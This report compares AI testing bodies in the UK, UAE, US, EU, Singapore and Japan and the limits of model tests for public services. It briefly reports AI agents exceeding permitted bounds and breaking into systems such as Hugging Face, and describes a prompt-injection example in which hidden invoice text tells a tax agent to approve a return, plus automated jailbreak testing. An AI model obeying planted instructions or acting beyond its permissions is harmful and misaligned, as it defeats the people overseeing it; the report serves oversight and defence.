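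There is decent evidence that AISI has not become lenient towards AI companies. In its reports on unauthorised attacks by agents, it named the Anthropic and OpenAI models responsible, which must have been unwelcome to both companies.

AISI cannot act on its findings, however, because the companies decide what to release.

### Independence from the government

Until the summer of 2026, AISI was a directorate of DSIT, the science department. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and his government abolished that department. Science policy went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has posts there and in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work for the prime minister.

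It is unclear which of the two now runs AISI. AISI's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November, still places the institute in DSIT. The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave evidence to MPs in October alongside the most senior official of the Cabinet Office and a director general from the new business department.

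In either place, AISI is a unit under a minister, and a prime minister can move, merge or close it without an Act of Parliament. This matters more for its independence than the choice between the two. The National Audit Office, by contrast, has its position set in law.

Ministers also control the money and much of the agenda. The government announced £120 million for AISI in October 2026. The Budget then put £500 million into a wider group of projects, including testing frontier AI, building cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Generous funding lets AISI hire people who could earn more elsewhere, and it is hard to see how it could do its job without them. But under the declaration on audit offices, the government of the day should not control an auditor's resources, and it does control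 AISI's. Burnham has also given AISI diplomatic work. It is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and he has offered its expertise to other countries.

Ministers can probably also decide what AISI publishes, since a directorate has no legal identity apart from its department and the minister answers for what it does. AISI publishes a great deal, including some findings that are unflattering to itself. Nobody has shown that a minister has suppressed a result, but AISI has no legal right to rely on if one tried.

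#### Answering to Parliament

An audit office reports directly to Parliament, while AISI mostly reports through ministers. In 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to keep both Houses informed of AISI's work.

In 2026 the Commons business committee found that it had little influence over AISI. In July it asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and the future of work. AISI did not confirm anything until September, and then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to de Zoete, that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for an answer within eight days and sent the minister a copy.

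De Zoete appeared on 13 October, about three months after the first request. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since the government changed in the month of the request and AISI's agents went outside their permitted bounds in the last week of that month. Still, MPs had no quick way to question the institute about that incident or anything else, and had to escalate politely, much as they do with private companies.

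The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommends in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that AISI become an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, with no regulatory role. A law to do this could define AISI's remit, protect its right to publish and require it to report to Parliament, but would not by itself give it access to models for testing.

### What the Commons committee recommended

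Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and calls its work "invaluable". It also lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, several of them in what AISI can do. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Burnham's party, so the criticism does not come only from the opposition.

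The committee found that no law entitles anyone in the UK to examine a model. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, or that companies will disclose incidents.

Companies can also publish safety claims that nobody else has checked. For example, a company can announce that its new safeguards stop a model from helping with biological weapons even if AISI was not given the chance to test them. The committee wants someone other than the company to check such claims.

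The report also identifies the lack of any power to restrict or halt the use of a model, including when AISI and a company interpret the same evidence differently. The committee does not want AISI to settle such disputes and proposes a separate regulator. It argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society should accept.

I would not read this as an attack on the voluntary arrangement, and neither should the companies.

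 The committee asks the government to protect and strengthen both the cooperation and AISI's ability to recruit.

The government normally has two months to answer a committee, so its response would be due by mid-January 2027. Its last detailed exchange with Byrne before the report was noncommittal. Narayan (2026) wrote in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

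### The letter of 29 November

AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November. He read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and a transcript appears in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up development. Although "highly uncertain", they believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the directors warn that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

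The letter is better evidence of AISI's independence from companies than from ministers. It was blunt about companies that AISI depends on for access, but Burnham asked AISI to publish it, and it supported a policy he was about to announce.

Burnham set out four principles at the same hearing:

- People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
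- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps by working inside the companies.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Byrne welcomed the principles as an echo of his committee's report, but they are much softer. The committee wants powers in law, whereas Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Burnham hopes to turn the principles into an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

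Byrne also pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI. Experts working inside a company would see more than AISI does now, but they would gain little independence if the company could still decide what they publish.

### Would legal powers help?

The voluntary arrangement has worked better than a sceptic might have predicted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Companies have also given it help that would be hard to require by law, such as conversations with the staff who built a model. A company that was legally compelled to cooperate might send its lawyers instead and hand over only what the law required.

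But goodwill is least reliable when it is most needed, because a company with something to hide, or one in a close race with a competitor, has the strongest reason to refuse. Onwurah asked the government in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

A British law would also have limits, because most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. The UK could do little more than make access a condition of selling in Britain. Such a law might still have helped in September, because the White House made a request, which a company with a legal duty in Britain would have had good reason to decline. The company would probably have obeyed a binding order from Washington.

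Separating the regulator from the tester partly addresses the worry that companies would be less candid with AISI. The regulator would demand access to the model and AISI would examine it, much as the financial regulator can commission a skilled person to report on a firm. Companies might still hold back if they knew that AISI's results could lead to a ban. But AISI already passes findings to national security bodies, and the companies have kept talking to it. The risk seems worth taking to give the regulator a power of access that it would rarely have to use.

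### If the system belonged to another department

If AISI were to test the model with which DWP is trying to select Universal Credit claims for review, some things would be easier than with a company. No foreign government could object, and the prime minister could tell DWP to cooperate.

Nearly everything else would be harder. AISI would have no more right to DWP's data than it has to Anthropic's models. DWP could let AISI test the model's security but not its false positive rate. A bad result would threaten savings that the whole government is counting on, and the ministers responsible for AISI sit in the same cabinet as the minister for DWP. Burnham has created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, both to pursue AI's benefits and to manage its risks. If those aims conflicted over DWP's model, ministers could argue about it in private.

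It is also unclear who would act on a finding. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a patchwork of regulators with no single coordinating body, and its examples of harm include the profiling of prisoners, a government activity.

Burnham's principle of independent verification is aimed at AI developers, and the government has been less strict with its own departments. After a cyberattack forced DWP services offline in November, he ordered an urgent investigation into the cause but asked DWP itself to take forward the expert-led review of the lessons. The government's cyber security bill will bind providers of essential services such as energy and water, but ministers have promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to government services.

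AISI could avoid some of these difficulties with a written agreement, published before the test began. The agreement would let AISI choose the questions, give DWP a fixed time to correct factual errors, set a publication date and require the full report to be sent to Parliament. DWP would have to sign it, and a later minister could abandon it, but breaking a public promise is more awkward than quietly not publishing a report.

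## How do the UAE and other countries test AI?

The UK's institute mostly tests models that private companies are about to release. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has opened a national laboratory whose intended customers also include government bodies that want to check their own AI before using it. The United States, Singapore, Japan and the EU also have testing bodies, but their powers are quite different.

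### The minister and the lab

The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, does not run the laboratory, though he is much better known than the people who do. He became the world's first minister for artificial intelligence in 2017, and later also took on the digital economy and remote work. His official biography, UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, covers strategy, investment and attracting talent. Its description of the country as a "prime test-bed for AI innovations" refers to trying out new products, not to officials examining them. According to UAE Government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO* (2025), a page on the state's web portal, his duties include improving government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them.

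In June 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, merged Al Olama's office with the federal digital government department and the data office. Al Olama chairs the resulting Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which answers to the cabinet, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. The Authority sets standards for AI and must ensure that federal bodies comply with them, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. It may therefore audit other departments, since ensuring compliance requires some form of checking. But there is no public sign that the Authority, or the minister's office before it, has tested a model or system itself.

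The National AI Test and Validation Lab comes under the Cyber Security Council, which writes the UAE's cyber security policies. The Council's head, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, and three companies announced the lab on 4 May 2026 in a joint press release (Open Innovation AI, 2026). The Council was already offering "AI reliability testing" in November 2025, along with similar services for software, hardware and signals, according to Aletihad's *UAE approves National Encryption Policy, issues executive regulation* (2025).

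The Council also runs a scheme, described in the UAE Government's *National Cyber Security Accreditation Program*, that accredits organisations for meeting basic security standards. An organisation could hold this accreditation and still use an untested AI agent.

### What the lab tests

The lab is in Abu Dhabi, as Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* reports, and was already operating when the Council announced it. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, supplies the network and some of the testing software. Open Innovation AI, a UAE company, supplies the rest of the software, and Emircom, a telecommunications company, is a further partner. They list six areas of testing:

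- whether the model is robust and safe
- whether attackers can talk it into breaking its rules
- whether it leaks private data
- whether anyone has tampered with the model's files on the way from the supplier
- what an agent could do with the tools it can use
- whether the system complies with UAE rules on AI, cloud computing and cyber security.

In May 2026 the UAE launched an AI agent that helps tax officials check companies' returns, though it has published few details of how it works. A company could try to trick an agent like this by uploading an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to mark the return as correct. A person would not see the line, but the agent might read it and obey. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The damage depends partly on the agent's tools, because an agent that can only draft a note for an official is less dangerous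 than one that can close the case.

The lab has not set out its procedure step by step, but automated attack tools generally work similarly. The tool produces many variants of known attacks, often by having a language model rewrite them. It sends these to the system being tested and records the replies. A second model or a fixed rule decides whether each attack succeeded, and the tool reports the share that did. Staff can repeat the process whenever the system changes or someone discovers a new kind of attack.

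Cisco publicly demonstrated the method in January 2025, when its researchers sent 50 harmful requests from a public test set to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The model blocked none of them. The test cost less than $50, which is cheap enough to test many systems this way.

A good result is harder to interpret. If 300 random attacks of one type all fail, the true success rate for that type could still be nearly 1%, by the same arithmetic as for AISI's repeated runs. That figure applies only to attacks picked at random from the lab's stock, whereas real attackers look for something the lab has not thought of. AISI's specialists have always found a way in eventually, but an automatic tool may stop long before they would.

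### Checking against standards

The lab also compares systems with four international frameworks. ISO 42001 is the management standard mentioned earlier. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of methods people have used to attack AI systems. The OWASP lists, from a software security non-profit, describe common weaknesses in language models and agents. The fourth framework is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary guide to managing risk.

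These are sensible references, but none of them includes a pass mark for a model. A tester can use the OWASP list to decide what to attack, but the lab or the Council has to decide how many successful attacks are too many.

The Council has its own public security policy. The UAE Government's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* summarises the policy's minimum requirements, which include an inventory of AI systems, control over who can access the training data, human oversight of critical decisions, and thorough testing. Most of these concern an organisation's procedures, so an auditor could check many of them from documents. The announcement of the lab gives no thresholds or sample tests, so an outsider can't tell from it how a system passes.

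### The certification mark

Systems that pass receive a national certification mark, but it is unclear whether any system is required to have one. The press release says the lab is open to government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, banks, hospitals and AI developers, but mentions no requirement to use it and no penalty for not using it. Al Kuwaiti says he wants the lab to vouch for the security of all AI models and agents used in the country. A voluntary scheme would not achieve that, because owners of insecure systems have the least reason to submit them.

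The government could fairly easily make the mark compulsory for its own systems. In November 2026 the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform for federal agents with a single access gateway for federal bodies, and added a section on buying AI to the government's financial rules, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Either the gateway or the new section would be a natural place to require a certificate. Certification may become compulsory in health first, as the cabinet has ordered a law on licensing and accrediting medical AI.

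The partners promise a mark but don't promise to publish test reports. Someone who sees the mark on a government chatbot will know that the system passed, but not which version the lab tested, which tests it ran, or how many other systems failed. The mark could also go out of date quickly. Open Innovation AI's chief executive, Abed Benaichouche, accepts that testing "cannot be a one-time exercise", but the announcement doesn't cover when certificates expire.

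### Half the government in two years

In April 2026, less than two weeks before the lab opened, Sheikh Mohammed set a target of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as wanting "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers and senior officials partly on how quickly they make the change.

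The programme has moved fast. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, and the government launched four AI agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features*, 2026). In June, 50 federal bodies began 90-day efforts to build their own agents, according to Middle East AI News. On 27 November the government named 17 technology partners for FedAI (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). Mira, an assistant that will let people request government services in their own language, is due in March 2027.

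One of the programme's targets is to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. This presumably means cutting errors by 90%, for example from 10 in every 100 decisions to one, because accuracy that is already 90% cannot rise by 90%. To show this, the government would need to know the true error rate before and after the change, which requires the kind of random checks described earlier. Under the framework described in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each ministry's own team, headed by its minister, sets the indicators for evaluating the change.

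In December the government put some limits on the agents through a new federal law. It requires human review of decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI produces, and does not let AI take over the decision-making powers of public authorities (The National, *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government*, 2026). This is a considerable retreat from autonomous decision-making, at least on paper. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) also mentions transparency and individual rights among the law's aims. But human review does not replace a test before launch. If agents handle half of all government operations, officials will have many outputs to review, and the programme also aims to halve the time that operations take. Under that pressure, officials may approve most of what the agents propose.

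### The case for the lab, and the doubts

The lab's great advantage is that it accepts agents and finished applications as well as models, so it can test the system a ministry will actually use, including its tools and data connections. AISI did something similar when it tried to break the safeguards of a single chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, but most of its work is on companies' models. The UAE lab also aims to examine systems before they affect anyone, whereas audit offices usually examine them afterwards.

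Benaichouche expects the lab to analyse "tens to hundreds of thousands" of agents a year, compared with three algorithms for the Netherlands Court of Audit. If a specialist spent one hour on each of 100,000 agents, the lab would need about 60 full-time staff for that work alone, so most of the tests will have to be automated. That is reasonable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but one that checks tax returns should get weeks of human review, and the lab has not explained how it will choose which agents people will review.

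The six areas also leave out much of what has gone wrong in public services. They don't cover error rates for different groups or the legal basis for a decision. Robodebt, for example, could have passed every test of its resistance to hackers. Similarly, the lab could show that the tax agent ignores hidden instructions and keeps its data safe without finding out whether it wrongly flags small firms more often than large ones.

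The lab's suppliers may have conflicts of interest. Cisco and Open Innovation AI sell products for protecting AI systems, and Open Innovation AI also sells a platform for running them. If the lab finds a weakness, the system's owner may want to buy a fix from the company whose software found it. If a ministry runs its agents on Open Innovation AI's platform, the company's tools will be used to test a system that depends partly on its own product.

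British garages that carry out the annual car safety test have a similar conflict of interest, because they also sell repairs. Drivers have some protection, since the reasons for failing a car are public and drivers can appeal to a government agency. The UAE could copy both safeguards and test the most important systems with a second company's tools as well. The Council's control of the lab helps only if its own staff can recognise when the suppliers' tools have missed something.

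The larger conflict is within the state, because the Council belongs to the same government that has promised to move half its services to agents by 2028. A lab that delayed a ministry's agent for three months would put the minister's performance assessment at risk. The new AI and Data Authority has the same conflict within its own mandate because it combines AI oversight with digital government, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Its chairman told officials in May that governments slow to adopt agents risk falling behind.

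None of this proves that the lab will be lenient. A cyber security agency has good reason to want agents to be secure, since it has to deal with the attacks. It has less incentive to catch faults that only claimants or taxpayers would notice. The lab could easily show that it does reject some systems by publishing the number that failed.

### The United States

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. It relies on agreements with companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements with both CAISI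 and AISI to test the company's frontier models and safeguards.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, and some of its most detailed public results are about Chinese ones. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The invented tax agent had the same weakness, and the result would be useful to any ministry choosing a model. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as proof of American dominance in AI. This shows that the United States, like the UAE, both promotes AI and examines it, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

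A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. AISI needs about that long for its automated tests and a first round of manual ones. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive, because a company that has seen a competitor's models withdrawn will think carefully before refusing a voluntary test.

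The framework may therefore give American testers better access than AISI has, but the public learns little from it. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news outlet.

#### What American agencies buy

The framework covers models that companies sell to everyone, so an agency that buys one still has to find out whether it suits the job. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try several companies' models to help them choose between products. USAi does not test what happens when an agency connects a model to its own files and gives it to busy staff. Under the White House memorandum described earlier, the agency does that testing itself if the use is high-impact.

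NIST has a much older programme that is closer to an independent test of a public-service algorithm. For more than two decades, it has tested companies' face-matching software on large collections of official photographs and published the results under the companies' names. A 2019 report by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, many algorithms produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The gap varied widely between algorithms, so a buyer could avoid the worst ones.

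NIST's testing is a better model for a ministry than a certification mark in one respect, because buyers can compare error rates instead of learning only that a product passed. But NIST tests only the software, not a particular police force's threshold, photographs or staff. The British tests of police software had the same limit.

### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. In 2025, the country's media and telecommunications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it had set up. In the pilot, 16 testing firms examined real applications of generative AI at 17 organisations, including Changi General Hospital, a public hospital.

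The pilot's lessons apply to government services almost everywhere. The testers had to work out what could go wrong in each particular use, because they could learn little about this from general scores for the underlying model. Ready-made test data was rarely suitable. They often had to examine the steps inside an application, such as which documents it had retrieved, as well as its final answer. However, the organisations had volunteered for the pilot, and organisations with something to hide were unlikely to do so.

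Singapore's government also tests its own products. GovTech, the agency that builds many of the state's digital services, has a tool called Litmus that public bodies can use to check their AI applications for unsafe answers. This is useful quality control, but it is not independent testing, because GovTech is part of the same government and builds some of the applications itself.

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cyber security. The institute has mainly written guides, including one on evaluating AI and one on attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It cannot compel anyone to follow them. A 2025 law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but contains no penalties.

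Japanese ministries have separate rules for the generative AI they buy. Since 2025, guidelines from the Digital Agency, which runs the government's computer systems, have required each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer and report high-risk projects to a central advisory board. This gives someone outside the ministry a chance to object before a project starts. The guidelines deal with systems that generate text, so they do not cover a traditional risk score like DWP's.

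### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Office can then require changes, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

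AISI has nothing like this. The EU Office started without AISI's experience of testing, and in 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outsiders to help build and run its evaluations. It could still take years to become as good as AISI at finding dangerous abilities, whatever the law allows it to demand.

These powers cover models and the companies that make them. If a ministry builds a scoring model to select benefit claims, national authorities enforce the Act's rules, with the limits described earlier.

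| Body | Host | What it tests | Power to compel a test | What it publishes | Systems used by government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE lab | Cyber Security Council | Models, agents and applications, mainly for security | None announced | A mark for systems that pass | Yes, if their owners submit them |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Frontier models, mainly for security risks | None of its own, but the department has export controls | Some results, notably on Chinese models | Only through the models agencies buy |
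| Singapore's institute and regulator | A university; the media regulator | Models, and applications in a pilot | None for these tests | Methods and lessons | Some, by consent |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Mainly develops test methods | None | Guides and tools | Indirectly, through guidance |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | General-purpose models | Yes, with fines | Mainly guidance and a code of practice | Only through the models they contain |

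The body with the clearest power to require tests cannot require one of a ministry's scoring model. The body most interested in government systems appears to depend on ministries to volunteer their systems for testing.

### The international network

An international network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UAE was not among them. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

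The network's members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot inspect anyone. Joint tests help because two laboratories may get different results from the same model. In one exercise, published in 2025, the members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, with requests for private information, help with crime and other things the models should refuse. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Language models used to mark the responses sometimes disagreed with human markers, so people still had to check the marking.

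This matters for an assistant like Mira, which is supposed to serve people who speak dozens of languages. If the UAE lab tested it only in Arabic and English, someone writing in Malayalam or Tagalog might get past safeguards that worked in the test, or get worse answers. Arabic was not one of the ten languages in the joint exercise, so the lab would have to do much of this testing itself.

Politics may shape the network as much as science does. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and would publish its best practice on evaluating models when the institutes met in July. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she denied this would weaken ties with the United States. Five months later the White House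 asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI. The institutes can agree on testing methods, but most still depend on a few American companies, and sometimes on the American government, for access to the models.

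## Can an institute's model tests replace an audit of the service?

An institute's model tests cannot replace an audit of the service because they cover only the model. The service a claimant deals with also includes guidance, records, staff and an appeal process. The tests are still useful to a department that buys a frontier model, but not to one that has built its own small fraud score.

### A chatbot for carers

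Suppose a department pays an allowance to people who look after a disabled relative, and sets up a chatbot to answer questions about it. The chatbot runs on a frontier model that AISI tested before the model was released. It searches the department's guidance and writes an answer from the pages it finds. The public and the department's call centre staff can both use it.

The department would learn from AISI's results whether the model can help people attack computers or make biological weapons, and how long specialists needed to get past its safeguards. It should want to know this because some people will try to make a government chatbot produce something harmful. But nearly all the chatbot's users will be carers who want to know whether they qualify.

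The allowance stops when a carer earns more than £200 a week. Last year the limit was £190, and an old guidance page still gives that figure. If the chatbot's search finds that page, it will tell someone who earns £195 that she earns too much. The model will have summarised the page correctly, so no test of the model would find the error.

The answers may also be worse for some claimants than for others. The chatbot could be right 92% of the time for nine in ten carers and 72% of the time for the rest, and the department could still truthfully report 90% accuracy. The remaining tenth might be people who write in a second language, or who look after two relatives and come under a more complicated rule. An auditor would need to know the allowance well to think of those groups, and then have to test enough questions from each.

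A call handler with a long queue may read out the chatbot's answer unchanged, even if the caller has mentioned something that should change it. An auditor would have to listen to calls to find out how often this happens.

People can normally appeal when a department refuses their claim, but the carer on £195 never made a claim, so she has no decision to appeal against. An auditor would ask whether the department keeps a record of what the chatbot told her, and whether it would backdate her allowance if she discovered the mistake.

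The service will also change after the test. The first prototype of GOV.UK Chat dates from July 2023, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) has since replaced most of the software around the model. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that early access to a model cannot reveal every risk, because some appear only once companies and public agencies use it.

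### Who tested what on GOV.UK Chat

AISI helped to attack the safeguards of GOV.UK Chat, while the Government Digital Service (GDS) measured the chatbot's accuracy itself. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Users made 508 attempts to trick it during two pilots, and all failed.

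These are good results, and GDS defines accuracy strictly, so answers often fail because they address only part of the question. But GDS, as the chatbot's owner, chose the measure, the sample and which figures to publish. In the second pilot, 641 people used the chatbot through Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, which excluded anyone with only an Android phone. GDS also reports that 73% of users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful, but it analysed 45 survey responses in that pilot, so the figure probably represents 33 people.

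GDS developed the chatbot's filters in consultation with the teams that attacked it, including AISI, so AISI's part was not quite an outside check either. Consulting testers is a sensible way to build a safe product, but auditors normally avoid examining something they helped to design.

### A fraud score that AISI would never see

Now suppose the same department uses 4,000 past investigations to train a model that picks out carers who may be hiding their earnings. The model has 20 inputs and runs on an ordinary laptop.

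AISI would not ordinarily come across this model, because it selects the most capable models for testing and this one cannot write text or plan a cyber attack. AISI's usual tests would not work on it either, because they consist of written tasks and the fraud score accepts only a row of numbers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AISI's scope as the security risks of advanced AI, as opposed to assurance "across the entire AI value chain".

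Simple tools can still do a lot of harm. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, tried to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In February 2026, Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that in 63% of cases people had not permanently left. She said some might have come home over the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. The fault was in the data, so even a perfect model would have made the same mistakes. An auditor who phoned 50 of the families would probably have found the fault within days.

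### The Open Data Institute's test

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has measured how well language models answer questions about public services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit's researchers and their partners used a language model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK. The model imitated the style of people who ask for advice on internet forums, and wrote each question for an invented person with an age, an income, a level of education and a home in one of the four UK nations. Three people checked a sample of 100.

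The researchers tested 11 models on 7,355 of the questions, except that four of OpenAI's models answered only 500. The models did not search GOV.UK. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer. The score combines precision (P), the share of the model's claims that the reference answer supports, with recall (R), the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1:

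score = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

For example, suppose the reference answer contains 8 facts, and a model makes 12 claims, of which 6 are supported. P is 0.5, R is 0.75 and the score is 0.6.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Declined to answer | Claims beyond the number of facts in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 7 |
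| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 6 |

Every model's median was higher than its average, which means most answers were good and a minority were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2 had a better median than Claude but a worse average. The models almost never declined to answer, so a user would have had little warning of a bad answer.

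In one example from the Open Data Institute, a model answered that people can get Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for those who bring up a child whose parents have died, only if the child has died. Another told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. A third wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order, which could have led someone to spend money on a lawyer unnecessarily.

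The researchers also showed the models three sample answers in the concise style of GOV.UK. Six of the 11 models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower than before. A department that tells its chatbot to keep answers short should therefore retest the chatbot's accuracy.

The exact scores may not be reliable. To get its average, Claude must have had at least 77% of its claims marked as supported, even though it made 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers had facts. Either Claude repeated itself a lot or the marking was generous. The model that marked the answers was also one of the 11 tested, and came third. Majithia and colleagues report that human checks on a sample agreed well with the marking, but they acknowledge that the marker may have favoured its own answers. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

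I would trust the overall pattern more than the ranking. Llama 3.3, a generally much less capable model, scored slightly higher on average than ChatGPT 5.2. The model that marked the answers is from the same family as Llama 3.3, which may explain part of this, but the result still suggests that a model's general capability is a poor guide to how well it knows the rules on maternity grants.

The scores also do not apply to GOV.UK Chat, which searches the official guidance before it answers. GDS says its chatbot answers questions about government better than the popular consumer assistants do. An outsider could check this by asking the chatbot the Open Data Institute's questions. The researchers have kept part of the dataset private, so a developer could not prepare for those questions.

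### Scanning the government's own code

AISI has also worked on real government systems. In weekly sessions over a month in 2026, staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to look for security weaknesses in code that the government had already made public. AISI and the NCSC supplied specialists. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, led the exercise and published the official account, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, that June.

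The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Some of the weaknesses were already known or under control. The most serious could have let an attacker log in without permission, see private data or run commands on a government machine. In one case, an outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed change to an important digital service's code, and an automatic process would run part of the comment as a command. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had used them.

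The centre concluded that how people organised the work mattered more than which model they used. One team had a series of AI agents challenge each other's findings before a person checked every line. The centre also warned that a model may do well in tests without being much use on real systems.

AISI found much the same when it examined its own research platform for two weeks. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the whole exercise used less than £1,000 of computing. For under £150, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. Asking a model to read the source code took the least effort to set up but the most human time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the many exaggerated alarms it raised.

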